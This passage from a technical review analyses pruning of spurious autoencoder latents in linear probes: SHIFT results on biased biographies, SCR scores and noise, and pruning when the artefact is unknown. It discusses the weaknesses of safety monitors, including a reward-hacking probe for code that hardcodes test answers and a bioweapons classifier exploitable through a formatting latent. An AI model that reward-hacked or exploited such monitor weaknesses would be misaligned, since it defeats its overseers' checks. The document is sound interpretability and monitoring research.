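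Deleting more latents doesn't always have a larger effect. In the same experiment, deleting the 96 most important shared latents raised the share of changed answers to 31%, but deleting all 126 lowered it to 10%. The last 30 had been pushing the answers in the opposite direction, so removing them partly cancelled the earlier changes.

### When retraining brings the artefact back

Retraining the probe after pruning refits its weights so that it makes better use of the remaining latents. But retraining uses the same biased labels, so it also favours weights that pick up the artefact again.

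This can happen in the earlier complaints example. The full-stop latent agreed with the label on 95% of the training messages, and the core latent, which responds to expressions of dissatisfaction, agreed on 85%. We can add a third latent that responds to sentence endings and matches the full-stop latent on 95% of messages, with random mismatches.

While the full-stop latent is available, the third latent adds no information, so its best weight is zero. Pruning the full-stop latent without changing the other weights makes the probe predict from the core latent. The probe is then right on 85% of new messages, even if full stops no longer predict complaints.

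If they retrain the probe instead, the third latent becomes useful. It agrees with the label on

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5%

of the training messages, so its weight is log(0.905/0.095) ≈ 2.25, which exceeds the core latent's 1.73. The retrained probe always follows the sentence-ending latent. Once full stops stop predicting complaints, its accuracy is 50%, exactly what it was before the pruning.

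Testing on data from the training source would favour the wrong probe. The retrained probe scores 90.5% on that data and the other scores 85%, so the artefact's return looks like an improvement.

In this example, retraining does no harm if the third latent matches the full-stop latent on fewer than about 89% of messages, because it then agrees with the label less often than the core latent does, so the probe relies on the core latent. Real probes have many inputs, so several weaker traces could together cause the same problem. On the biographies, however, retraining improved accuracy without bringing back the reliance on gender, so any remaining traces were apparently too weak to matter.

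### What stays in the reconstruction error

Traces of a spurious feature can remain in the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the error alone, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the raw activations. Where the latents had done worse than the raw activations, adding the error classifier's predictions to the latents closed the gap.

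They did not investigate this further, but they suggest that the cause is shrinkage. The penalty on total activation makes the latents' activations smaller than they should be, so a remnant of each feature stays in the error. A simple case shows how. Suppose a single feature is present with strength s along a direction d of length one. The activation z that minimises

½(s − z)² + λz

is z = s − λ, provided that s is larger than λ. Subtracting zd from the activation therefore leaves λd behind.

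A probe that keeps its old weights is hardly affected by this remnant, because the feature's contribution to the score has fallen from s(w · d) to λ(w · d). But the remnant appears whenever the feature is present, so a retrained probe can recover the feature by giving the direction d a larger weight. Repeating the experiment with an autoencoder that has no such penalty could test this explanation. If the error still worked as well, it would probably contain features for which the dictionary has no accurate latents.

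The reconstruction error can also contain most of the information a probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues examined a published probe for reward hacking, which distinguishes correct code from code that passes its visible tests by hardcoding the answers. The reconstruction accounted for 26% of the probe's margin, the gap on which its decisions are based, and the error accounted for 74%.

Pruning this probe therefore had little effect. Deleting 50 of its most important latents changed 32.7% of its predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the original activations with those latents subtracted. Deleting 100 latents raised the second figure to only 4.5%. Testing the pruning only on reconstructions would have greatly overestimated its effect on the real probe. Splitting the margin in this way takes little compute and is worth doing before reading latents.

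### Correlated and split latents

An artefact can also survive in latents that nobody pruned. For example, a dictionary may split gender across separate latents for pronouns, first names and family roles, each of which predicts gender fairly well. Marks and colleagues deleted a large number of latents from the biographies classifiers, which suggests that the unwanted information was widely spread. Such overlap may also be why removing 14 suspected shortcuts hardly affected Fomin's probe.

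Subtraction also removes only what the encoder detects. If a latent doesn't fire on a text that has the attribute, zᵢ is zero, nothing is subtracted, and the attribute remains in the activation, either in another latent or in the error. This is a particular risk when a specific latent has absorbed some of a general latent's cases, because deleting the general latent doesn't affect those cases. To check directly, one can train a new probe for the unwanted attribute on what remains after pruning. If the probe still does well, the deletion was incomplete.

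Autoencoders divide concepts into latents in a partly arbitrary way. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites evidence that latents change with dictionary size, and studies how they vary between training runs that differ only in random seed. A concept that takes up several dimensions can have more than one valid set of latents, much as different pairs of axes can describe the same position on a map. Pruning one latent from such a set may remove only part of the concept.

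A list of spurious latents made for one dictionary is of little use with another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when researchers retrain an autoencoder with a new seed. Common latents with a clear meaning tend to be stable, while rare ones vary much more. A latent for full stops would probably reappear, but one for the formatting of academic papers might not.

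Changes to the language model cause a similar problem. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* repeatedly trained two models on their own output and found that the original autoencoders reconstructed their activations less and less accurately. Fine-tuning the autoencoders mostly restored the reconstruction, but in Pythia the information needed for classification was still less concentrated in the top few latents. Probes that used every latent did not have this problem, so the information had not been lost. After such an update, anyone removing spurious latents would have to identify them again, and might have to delete more of them to remove the same artefact.

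## Pruning a spurious correlation that is known in advance

The best results for pruning come from experiments in which researchers created the spurious correlation themselves. They know which attribute is spurious, and they have test texts in which it no longer predicts the label. They can also train an oracle on such texts to measure how much accuracy there was to recover.

### SHIFT on the biographies

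The best-known example is the experiment by Marks and colleagues on a probe that classifies biographies as those of professors or nurses. Gender predicts profession perfectly in the training biographies and not at all in the test biographies. Using a method they call SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), they deleted the latents that a person had judged irrelevant, 55 in Pythia-70M and 43 in Gemma-2-2B, and then retrained the probe on the same biased biographies. They first released the Pythia results in 2024 and added Gemma in the version published in 2025.

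The table gives percentages on the test biographies. The gender columns show how often the probe's answer matches the person's gender, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female, so a probe that does not use gender scores about 50%.

| Probe | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
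| Random latents deleted | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant latents deleted | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant latents deleted, probe retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
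| Oracle | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, deleting the latents without retraining closes (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 86% of the gap between the unpruned probe and the oracle in average accuracy, and 76% in worst-group accuracy. With retraining, these figures rise to 100% and 96%. Marks and colleagues report the unpruned probe's average accuracy as 61.9% in both an earlier preprint and the published paper, though it is sometimes quoted as 63%.

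Deleting the same number of random latents had almost no effect, so the choice of latents matters. The researchers also used gender labels from the balanced data to pick the latents with the most influence on gender, but this did no better than the person's choices on Pythia and only 4.8 points better on Gemma. Deleting neurons worked much less well. A person could interpret almost none of them, and even when gender labels guided the choice, deleting neurons made the Gemma probe slightly less accurate, because the neurons that carry gender also help predict profession.

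### The weaker result on Gemma

On Gemma, deletion alone recovers only 30% of the gap in average accuracy and 42% of the gap in worst-group accuracy, even though the probe's answers are almost unrelated to gender afterwards.

In half of the test biographies, those of male professors and female nurses, gender and profession go together as they did in training. In the other half they conflict. When they go together, an answer that is right about profession is also right about gender. When they conflict, every answer is right about exactly one of the two. If P is the probe's accuracy on profession and G its accuracy on gender, then its accuracy on profession is

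P + G − ½ where the two go together, and

P − G + ½ where they conflict.

This gives 99.6% and 35.8% for the unpruned Gemma probe, and 77.5% and 74.5% after deletion. Gender now makes little difference, but accuracy has fallen by 22 points on the biographies that used to be easy.

The worst group, at 50.0%, must be one of the two conflicting groups, because otherwise another group's accuracy would exceed 100%. The other conflicting group is then at 99.0%. So the probe is nearly always right about, say, male nurses and right half the time about female professors, or the reverse. Since gender hardly matters any more, the probe seems to predict one profession far too often. Deletion probably shifted all the scores in one direction, and moving the threshold might have recovered much of the loss without changing the probe's weights.

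This inference assumes four groups of equal size, and one entry in the table doesn't fit that assumption. For the Pythia latents chosen using gender labels, the other two accuracies imply a worst-group accuracy of at least 68.4%, but the published figure is 62.9%. Either the groups weren't quite equal in size or the entry is wrong.

Marks and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck probe, which doesn't use an autoencoder. It classifies a text using only how close the text's representation is to each of a set of concepts. Like SHIFT, it needs no examples that break the correlation between gender and profession. On Gemma, it was 14 points more accurate than pruning without retraining and 5 points less accurate than pruning with retraining. The case for pruning on this task therefore depends a good deal on retraining, at least for the larger model.

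### Deleting words instead of latents

Gender is easy to find in a biography because it is mostly in words such as "she", "his" and "Mr". A method that detects only particular words might do as well on this task as one that detects concepts.

One autoencoder was trained on Pythia's embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them. A token has the same embedding wherever it appears, so this autoencoder's latents can respond only to particular tokens, not to their context. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated the Pythia experiment, deleting latents throughout the model raised accuracy from 59% to 88%, and deleting only embedding latents raised it to 86%.

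A separate replication in 2025 also measured performance on the worst group and tried deleting pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies. The table combines its results with those of the original experiment.

| Change, for Pythia-70M | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| Delete all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Delete only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
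| Delete only the 45 other latents | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete all 55 latents, retrain the probe | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Delete gendered words, train a probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Delete gendered words, train a probe at layer 4 | 86.5% | not reported |

Deleting only the 10 embedding latents gives 89% of the improvement in average accuracy from deleting all 55, and 93% of the improvement in worst-group accuracy. Deleting only the other 45 also gives fairly good average accuracy, so the two sets overlap in what they remove, but worst-group accuracy is much lower.

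Deleting the gendered words works as well as SHIFT with retraining, and it requires no autoencoder and hardly any language model. A probe trained on biased biographies without those words reached 92.7% using only the embeddings of a different model, averaged over each biography. An oracle trained on the same kind of input reached 89%, although this comparison comes from a single random seed.

The comparison with SHIFT slightly favors word deletion, because word deletion's best result uses layer 1, while SHIFT's probe uses layer 4. At layer 4, word deletion reached 86.5%, which is 6.6 points below SHIFT with retraining. Someone with only biased data would have had no direct way to know that layer 1 was the better choice. Still, deleting a few dozen words achieves most of the improvement at either layer.

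The replicators argue that the biographies are a bad test of SHIFT, because any method that can remove a handful of words will pass. They don't conclude that SHIFT itself is a bad method. Their argument seems right. The original result shows that pruning can remove an artefact tied to particular words, but not whether it can remove other kinds.

In principle, SHIFT has the advantage that a person reading latents would come across gender, whereas deleting words requires someone to think of it first. That advantage is weak here because counting which words differ most in frequency between the two classes of training biographies would very likely put "she" and "he" near the top.

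Pruning would have a clearer advantage if the spurious attribute were not marked by particular words. The same critics suggest testing it on probes for deception, or on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may score flattering answers above correct ones. A flattering answer and a correct one can use much the same words. Later experiments, including some that delete latents while fine-tuning the model, have had promising results on harder datasets, but at the time of the replication these datasets still used fairly artificial pairs of concepts.

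Karvonen and colleagues report one result more favourable to latents. A single autoencoder at layer 4, of the TopK type that keeps only the largest few activations, raised accuracy to 90%, slightly better than deleting latents at every layer with the older type of autoencoder. A good dictionary at the probe's own layer can therefore be enough, without intervening on the embeddings. However, the information about gender at layer 4 may still come from the pronouns.

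### From an experiment to a score

Karvonen and colleagues made SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders, the Spurious Correlation Removal score, or SCR. A researcher trains a biased probe, deletes N latents without retraining the probe, and computes

SCR = (A_pruned − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased),

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data. This is the share of the gap recovered, with an oracle as the reference.

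The simplest version selects latents by their attribution scores for a second probe trained on the unwanted attribute. Another uses attribution scores for the biased probe and has a language model filter the resulting list of latents. Scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter is mostly optional.

Chanin describes the selection rule differently, as choosing the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the unwanted attribute. Under that rule, a latent could be selected even if its direction is unrelated to what a probe reads, and deleting it would waste one of the N deletions. Anyone comparing SCR values from different sources should check which rule produced them.

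From the biographies, the researchers paired professors with nurses and architects with journalists, and used gender as the other attribute. From Amazon reviews, they paired product categories, such as books with CDs or software with electronics, and used the reviewer's sentiment as the other attribute. They averaged the scores over the pairs so that the result depended less on any one pair.

They chose pairs for which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate on both attributes. The two accuracies can't average more than 75%, because the attributes conflict on half of the balanced texts, and there the probe's answer can match only one of them. A probe that scores 95% on one attribute and 50% on the other relies almost entirely on the first, so pruning can change little.

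This requirement led the researchers to reverse the task for Gemma-2-2B. The Pythia probes relied mainly on gender, as in the original experiment, but the Gemma probes relied mainly on profession. For professors and nurses, the biased Gemma probe was 86% accurate on profession and only 64% on gender. The researchers therefore deleted latents for profession to improve the classification of gender. With the best autoencoder, accuracy rose to 83% on gender and fell to 65% on profession.

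Marks and colleagues found the opposite with the same model and the same two professions. Their biased Gemma probe was 82% accurate on gender and 68% on profession. Training settings may explain part of the difference. When Karvonen and colleagues trained the Gemma probe with large batches, its accuracy on gender was below 55%. If it was still nearly always right when the two attributes agreed, its accuracy on profession must have been about 95%, as good as an oracle's, without any pruning. How much a probe relies on a spurious attribute can thus depend on batch size, which most people would choose for convenience. With only biased data, though, nobody could tell whether a given setting had made the probe rely more on gender or on profession.

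### Typical scores

In *SAEBench* (2025), Karvonen, Rager and colleagues made SCR one of eight standard tests for autoencoders and applied them to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. They varied N from 5 to 500 and used 20 for their main results because a person could still read that many latents. They deleted latents completely to make the test strict. Adjusting a few important latents can change a model's behaviour, but an attribute disappears only if the deletion covers all the latents that carry it.

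Chanin later measured SCR on four widely used autoencoders. Each value is the average of five runs.

| Autoencoder | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
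| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |

Deleting ten latents recovers 12% to 29% of the gap, and the best value in the table is 41%. These values are far below the 86% from the original experiment on Pythia, but in line with the 30% on Gemma before retraining. The standard test differs from the original in using one autoencoder instead of one for each part of the model, an automatic rule instead of a person, and several pairs of classes instead of one. The model also affects the result. Still, someone pruning a new probe without retraining it should not expect to recover 86% of the gap, even when the spurious attribute is known and labelled.

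The best N also varies: it is 50 for the smaller Gemma dictionary, 100 for the larger one and for GPT-2, and 500 for Llama. Choosing N requires balanced data, and a wrong choice can lose half of the benefit or more. With the smaller Gemma dictionary, the score falls from 0.410 to 0.287 with too few deletions and to 0.302 with too many.

In *SAEBench*, larger dictionaries usually scored lower. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits each attribute among more latents, so a fixed number of deletions removes less of it. The pattern held when they varied the number of deletions, which suggests that the limit on deletions isn't the whole explanation. Chanin's results for the two Gemma dictionaries are less clear, because the smaller one scores higher at 10, 20 and 50 deletions but not at 100 or 500.

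Matryoshka autoencoders were the exception. They train several nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activations alone, which forces the smallest part to learn general features instead of splitting them up. On Gemma-2-2B they had the best SCR values in the usual range of sparsity, and their scores generally rose with dictionary size. The advantage didn't appear on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the smaller model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions. The evidence that Matryoshka autoencoders help with pruning therefore comes mainly from one model.

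### Noise

An autoencoder's SCR changes from run to run, because the test trains new probes on newly sampled data. Chanin scored the larger Gemma autoencoder five times with different random seeds. With ten deletions, the standard deviation s was 0.008. The difference between two single-run scores has a standard deviation of √2 · s, and since s itself comes from only five runs, the usual 95% threshold is

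2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s ≈ 0.031.

Two autoencoders whose scores differ by less than this threshold may be equally good. With 500 deletions, the threshold rises to 0.086. For GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was then 0.060, more than a quarter of the score.

Noise of this size matters when researchers compare variants of one method, though not when the autoencoders differ as much as the two Gemma dictionaries do at ten deletions. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each. At 5 or 10 deletions, each seed produced a different winner, so someone who trained each variant once would have picked a winner more or less by chance.

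Researchers still use SCR for such comparisons. *Aligned Training* (2026) proposes a new method for training autoencoders and reports consistently higher scores than standard training on Pythia-160M. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scores marginally higher when about 110 or fewer latents are active at a time. Above that, the new method scores higher, and its lead grows as more latents are active. A consistent lead across many autoencoders is better evidence than a single comparison, but a marginal advantage could easily be noise.

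### Whether the score measures quality

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin tested SCR on artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark in which every activation is a known combination of 16,384 features. The features are correlated and partly arranged in hierarchies, as those of a language model probably are. He picked pairs of features to stand in for profession and gender, trained biased probes on activations that contained both features or neither, and computed SCR for 35 autoencoders.

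A perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than some of the trained ones, and with many deletions, more accurate dictionaries tended to score lower. The probe's batch size also affected how closely SCR tracked dictionary accuracy. Across a slightly larger set of autoencoders, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79 with the standard batch size of 16 and 0.54 with a batch size of 64.

Chanin also changed the artificial data, for instance by making the features appear more often. The correlation ranged from 0.90 in one version to −0.10 in another. He considers this difference too large to be noise from sampling the tasks. But each value is a rank correlation across only five trained autoencoders, which is so imprecise that both could come from the same underlying value.

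The other main finding is that SCR with ten deletions fell during training for two of four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Over the whole run, the loss was roughly 0.09 and 0.05, which is substantial for a score that is often below 0.3. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that SCR rises during training and took that as evidence that the metric works. The two findings are compatible, since the score may rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. Karvonen and colleagues' training runs ended after 200 million tokens, and most of the rise came within the first 20 million, while Chanin's slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens of runs that lasted for 1.5 billion.

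Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using SCR to evaluate autoencoders. This advice seems sound, since a test that ranks a perfect dictionary below imperfect ones can mislead researchers, but it has less bearing on whether pruning works. If deleting ten latents recovers 29% of the gap for a set of probes, those probes have become more accurate on the balanced data, however faithful the dictionary is. A falling score could even correctly reflect that pruning has become less effective, if further training splits gender among more latents and makes it harder to remove.

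Unlike some other benchmarks, SCR also depends on the directions of an autoencoder's latents. When Chanin shuffled these directions in a Gemma autoencoder, each latent fired on the same texts as before but subtracting it removed an unrelated direction, and the score fell from 0.208 to −0.002. Accuracy on ordinary latent probes didn't change, because those probes use only the latents' activations. Replacing the autoencoder with a random one also reduced SCR to about zero. So the benefit of pruning in these experiments comes from what the autoencoder has learned, not from removing directions at random.

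### What the experimenter knows

All of these results depend on knowledge that a person with a failing probe usually lacks. Anyone with the labels and balanced data that SCR requires could train the probe on the balanced data instead.

SHIFT needs no gender labels, but the researchers already knew about the bias, and gender is very easy to recognise in a list of latents. A reader who sees latents for "she" and "her" in a probe for nurses can tell immediately that the probe relies on gender.

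The choice of examples also makes pruning look better. Karvonen and colleagues tested only biased probes that were at least 60% accurate on both attributes, so each probe had learned something about both the intended label and the spurious one. The averages therefore exclude probes that had learned only the spurious label, and pruning would leave those probes with no information about the intended one.

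Gender and sentiment are also unusually good candidates for removal. Language models represent both well, both have ordinary names, and datasets with labels for both already exist. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests of this kind cover only concepts with reliable labels, which are a small part of what a model represents. Real probes can rely on artefacts that nobody would have thought to label, such as the length of news articles.

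## Pruning when the artefact is not known in advance

Someone whose probe fails on new data usually doesn't know which artefact is responsible, or whether there is one. With neither balanced data nor labels for the artefact, they can only inspect the probe's latents and delete those that look irrelevant, without knowing whether this will help. Results under these conditions are much less encouraging than those on the biographies.

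### Cutting eight latents to one

The most direct test comes from Kantamneni and colleagues, who picked three shifted datasets on which latent probes did poorly:

- The "living room" task, with French translations as the shifted data.
- QNLI, a standard test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, with harder examples from GLUE-X.
- A task about whether a historical figure was a politician, from the group of datasets with altered names or cartoon characters.

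For each task, o1 ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers trained probes on the top k for every k from 1 to 8. If some of the eight are spurious and o1 ranks them near the bottom, a probe with fewer latents should do better on the shifted data than the full probe.

| Task | Change in shifted AUC from eight latents to one | Researchers' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "Living room" | +0.024 | Pruning works |
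| QNLI | +0.052 | Pruning works |
| Politician | 0.077, direction unclear | Pruning fails |

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the third result. In the main text of the February 2025 version, Kantamneni and colleagues write that the AUC on the politician task "increases" by 0.077 after pruning, but they then conclude that the task needs all eight latents, which makes sense only if the AUC fell. In an appendix, they list this task as the one where pruning failed. Judging from the rest of the paper, "increases" is almost certainly a slip for "decreases".

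With only three tasks, the direction of the 0.077 change in AUC matters a great deal. If the AUC fell, the average change across the tasks is almost exactly zero. If it rose, pruning helped on every task, by 0.051 on average. The calculations below assume it fell, which is much more likely.

### How much the gains amount to

On the living-room task, the probe with one latent has an AUC of 0.640 in French, so the probe with eight must have had about 0.616. Since the score in English is about 0.99, pruning recovered

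0.024 / (0.99 − 0.616) ≈ 6%

of the gap to the in-distribution score.

Perhaps a better choice of latents or weights would have recovered more. A rough upper limit follows from the French AUCs of the eight latents, which range from 0.451 to 0.648. Suppose that within each class the latents are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread in both classes. The best possible weighting then gives

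AUC = Φ(√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₈²)), where zᵢ = Φ⁻¹(AUCᵢ)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For these eight latents, the result is about 0.76.

Even a probe whose weights were chosen using French labels would therefore score far below 0.99. By this estimate, about three fifths of the gap would remain even with the best weights, because the latents carry much less information about the French texts. The assumptions are crude, since real latents are zero on most texts. Several of these latents also respond to similar words about houses, so they probably overlap and the true limit may be lower.

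The improvement of 0.024 may also have little practical value. As explained earlier, an AUC of 0.640 is what one would expect if the living-room latent fires on 28% of the French positives and on none of the negatives. Suppose that in the probe with eight latents, this latent has enough weight to put every text on which it fires at the top of the ranking. The other seven latents then decide the order of the remaining texts, and the AUC is

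0.28 + 0.72a,

where a is the probability that those seven latents rank a random remaining positive above a random negative. An AUC of 0.616 implies that a is about 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Pruning turns these comparisons into ties, which count as half, and this accounts for the whole gain.

If this is what happened, the pruned probe is hardly better as a monitor. It gives 72% of the positives the same score as all the negatives, so no threshold can separate those positives from the negatives. The latents that pruning removed did little harm, but the remaining one did not activate on most of the texts it should have detected.

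The gain may also be noise. With 150 positive and 150 negative examples, a single AUC near 0.64 has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between two probes can have a smaller standard error, because both classify the same texts and some of the error cancels. In the simple model with ties, the only remaining error comes from the ranking by the other seven latents, and the standard error of the difference is about 0.026, slightly larger than the gain.

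The changes on QNLI and the politician task are larger and more likely to be real. If the two probes' errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.045, and neither change would be clearly distinguishable from zero. Any positive correlation between the errors would make the standard error smaller.

Three tasks are also too few to show much about how pruning would do on others. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about −0.17 to +0.17, which includes both serious harm and substantial benefit. With this much variation between tasks, reliably detecting an average gain of 0.05 would take roughly 17 tasks.

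### Spurious latents or simply fewer latents

Pruning from eight latents to one removes relevant latents along with irrelevant ones. In the living-room probe, the latents that o1 ranked second to fourth respond to indoor settings, enclosed spaces and parts of a house. All three are reasonable evidence for the phrase "living room", but the one-latent probe excludes them. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of removing spurious latents with the effect of using fewer inputs.

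This could explain the failure on the politician task. Politicians come from many countries and periods, so a probe may need several latents to detect them. Keeping only one latent did harm, but deleting only the clearly irrelevant latents might have helped.

A control like the one in the biographies experiment would help separate the two effects by comparing o1's deletions with the same number of random deletions.

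In the living-room task, latent 122774, which o1 ranked first, also has the highest AUC in English. Keeping only the latent with the highest English AUC, without using the descriptions, would have produced the same probe and the same gain, so this result is not evidence that reading the descriptions helps.

Someone with only the original data also has no clear way to choose k. If the score fell sharply on validation data from the training source, that would show that one latent is too few. But deleting a spurious latent should also lower that score, since the latent predicts the label there. A fall in the validation score therefore doesn't show whether the deleted latent was useful evidence or an artefact.

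### Whether spurious latents are the main cause

Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious correlations are not the main reason their latent probes fail on shifted data. They argue that if spurious latents had caused most of the drop in accuracy, pruning them should have reversed most of it, but pruning recovered far less accuracy than the probes had lost.

This argument works only if the deletions removed the spurious latents and the remaining latents are good enough to reveal the benefit. If o1 ranked a spurious latent first, the one-latent probe would contain only that latent. A probe can both include spurious latents and lack good ones, and fixing only one of these problems may then help little.

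The conclusion is well supported for the living-room task. The pruned probe's one latent is clearly about the right concept, and a separate test with translated phrases confirmed that it doesn't fire on the French phrase. The researchers describe no comparable test of individual latents for the other two tasks. Their evidence that latents fail to transfer comes mainly from one latent and one language.

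The experiment is also narrow in other ways. Its probes had at most eight latents, while the paper's main probes had 16 or 128. A larger probe can include more spurious latents, though each may matter less. All three tasks used the same autoencoder, on one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers repeated many of their other experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, but not those on shifted data or interpretability, because of the extra work.

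The French test is also limited because it can only reveal artefacts that translation disrupts. Translating a text changes its words but may preserve its topic, relative length and final punctuation. If the probe relies on one of these, the artefact still predicts the label in French, and a latent that tracks it looks useful. The test may therefore understate how much harm spurious latents would do under other shifts.

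The dataset of human and ChatGPT-3.5 texts would have made a more informative test, because Kantamneni and colleagues had found a specific artefact in it, the final full stop. Someone could balance the endings of the test texts so that full stops no longer predicted the label, then compare the probe with and without the punctuation latent. This would measure the harm done by an artefact that nobody planted and that the latents helped to find.

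The conclusion therefore holds for the living-room probe and is plausible for similar shifts, but it has not been shown for latent probes in general. It also does not imply that a probe trained on data from two different sources has few spurious latents.

### A formatting latent in a bioweapons classifier

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting that counted towards "harmless" in their bioweapons classifier. This latent shows another way a test can hide the benefit of pruning. Deleting it and retraining the classifier lowered performance on three synthetic test sets, but not on two others or on the "human" set.

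The falls probably occurred because those three sets shared the artefact. The classifier's training data came from the same distribution as the first set, and the third was a translated or encoded copy of the second. Translation is a severe shift for many latents, but it doesn't change which prompts contain formatting instructions.

A simple example shows how the same deletion can appear harmful, helpful or pointless. Suppose that a test set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and that the latent fires on 12% of them. If 80% of those are harmless, it fires on 19.2% of the harmless prompts and 4.8% of the harmful ones. Used alone to identify harmless prompts, it would have an AUC of

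0.5 + (0.192 − 0.048)/2 = 0.572.

Deleting the latent removes information that is correct for this test set, so the score should fall. In another set, the latent might fire equally often on both classes, so its AUC would be 0.5 and its weight would only add errors. Deleting it should then help. In a third set, it might never fire, and deleting it would affect the score only through the retraining.

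The neutral result on the "human" set could therefore mean that the latent rarely fires there, or that the retrained classifier used other latents in its place. To tell which, one would need to know how often the latent fires in each class and whether the retrained classifier still responds to formatting.

Average performance is also a poor measure of the risk here. The dangerous error is to miss a harmful prompt because it contains formatting instructions. In the example, such prompts make up only 4.8% of the harmful ones, so missing many of them would hardly affect the overall score. Relying on this latent also made the classifiers exploitable, and removing that weakness could be worthwhile even if average performance fell slightly.

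The formatting latent was probably not the only artefact. Bricken and colleagues found that taking each latent's maximum over the whole prompt worked better on the synthetic sets, while reading only the last token worked better on the "human" set. They suggest that taking the maximum may overfit to the synthetic data, since it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. Other spurious correlations in that data may also have contributed. If so, deleting the formatting latent would still leave the classifier with plenty of other spurious latents.

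The researchers may have made this worse by choosing the penalty strength through validation on the first synthetic set, which has the same artefact as the training data. A classifier that kept the formatting latent would score higher on that set than one that ignored it.

### Deleting latents that depend on one dataset

The two experiments described so far rely on someone interpreting latents. In 2026, Fomin tested an alternative that needs no descriptions of the latents. He deleted those whose weights depend heavily on one training dataset, then measured performance on datasets left out of training. This is closer to the case where the artefact is unknown, but it requires many labelled datasets.

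For Llama-3.1-8B, deleting the 14 suspected shortcuts hardly changed the average AUC, but it had larger effects on some datasets. AUC rose by 2.8 points on the deepset dataset and fell by 2.4 points on jayavibhav. The gain is less certain than the loss because deepset has only 546 prompts, compared with 10,000 in jayavibhav.

For Gemma-3-27B, setting 22 suspected shortcuts to zero improved the aggregate result by 0.7 points. Of the seven repairs Fomin tried across the two models, only this one had a consistent positive effect, and the effect was small. If the 0.7 points refer to the latent probe's 76.2% accuracy on left-out datasets, pruning eliminated about 3% of the probe's errors.

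By comparison, using latents instead of raw activations raised accuracy by 7.9 points for the same model, from the dense probe's 68.3%. But on Llama the dense probe did better, with a pooled AUC of 0.912 against 0.838 for the latent probe. The choice between latents and raw activations therefore mattered about ten times as much as pruning, but the better choice differed between the two models.

Fomin attributes the small effect on Llama to redundancy, but his measurements suggest the effect was also small because the suspected shortcuts contributed relatively little before pruning. On average, each added 0.32 to the difference between the two classes' scores, compared with 1.08 for each of the more stable latents. If these averages apply to the 50 latents with the largest weights, 14 of which were suspected shortcuts, the shortcuts account for about a tenth of the difference that the 50 produce.

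The design of the test also limits what deletion can achieve. A latent counts as a shortcut if it loses much of its weight when one dataset is left out of training. A latent that gets most of its weight from Mosscap, the collection of attempts to extract a password, already has little weight when Mosscap is the test set, because the probe trained without it. Deleting the latent then changes little. When a different dataset is the test set, the latent has its usual weight but may seldom fire, so deleting it may again have little effect.

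Deletion can therefore make a large difference only if a latent gets its weight from one dataset and fires often in another. The changes on individual datasets show that such latents exist, but a latent that responds only to the format of a single dataset would hardly affect this test. The effect would probably be small even if the list of shortcuts were accurate, so a small effect is weak evidence that artefacts don't matter.

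The test also uses some information that would not be available for new data. To calculate retention, Fomin compared the weights of a probe trained on every dataset with those of probes trained without each one, so the list of latents to delete depends partly on the dataset left out for testing. A stricter version would compile a new list for each test set, using only the other datasets.

### Reducing weights instead of deleting latents

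Deletion requires a cutoff, and the choice of cutoff strongly affects how many latents count as shortcuts. A gentler option is to reduce each latent's influence in proportion to its retention. If zⱼ is the activation of latent j, wⱼ its weight and rⱼ its retention, its adjusted influence is

zⱼwⱼrⱼ.

A latent with a retention of 1 keeps its full influence, while one with a retention of 0.1 keeps a tenth.

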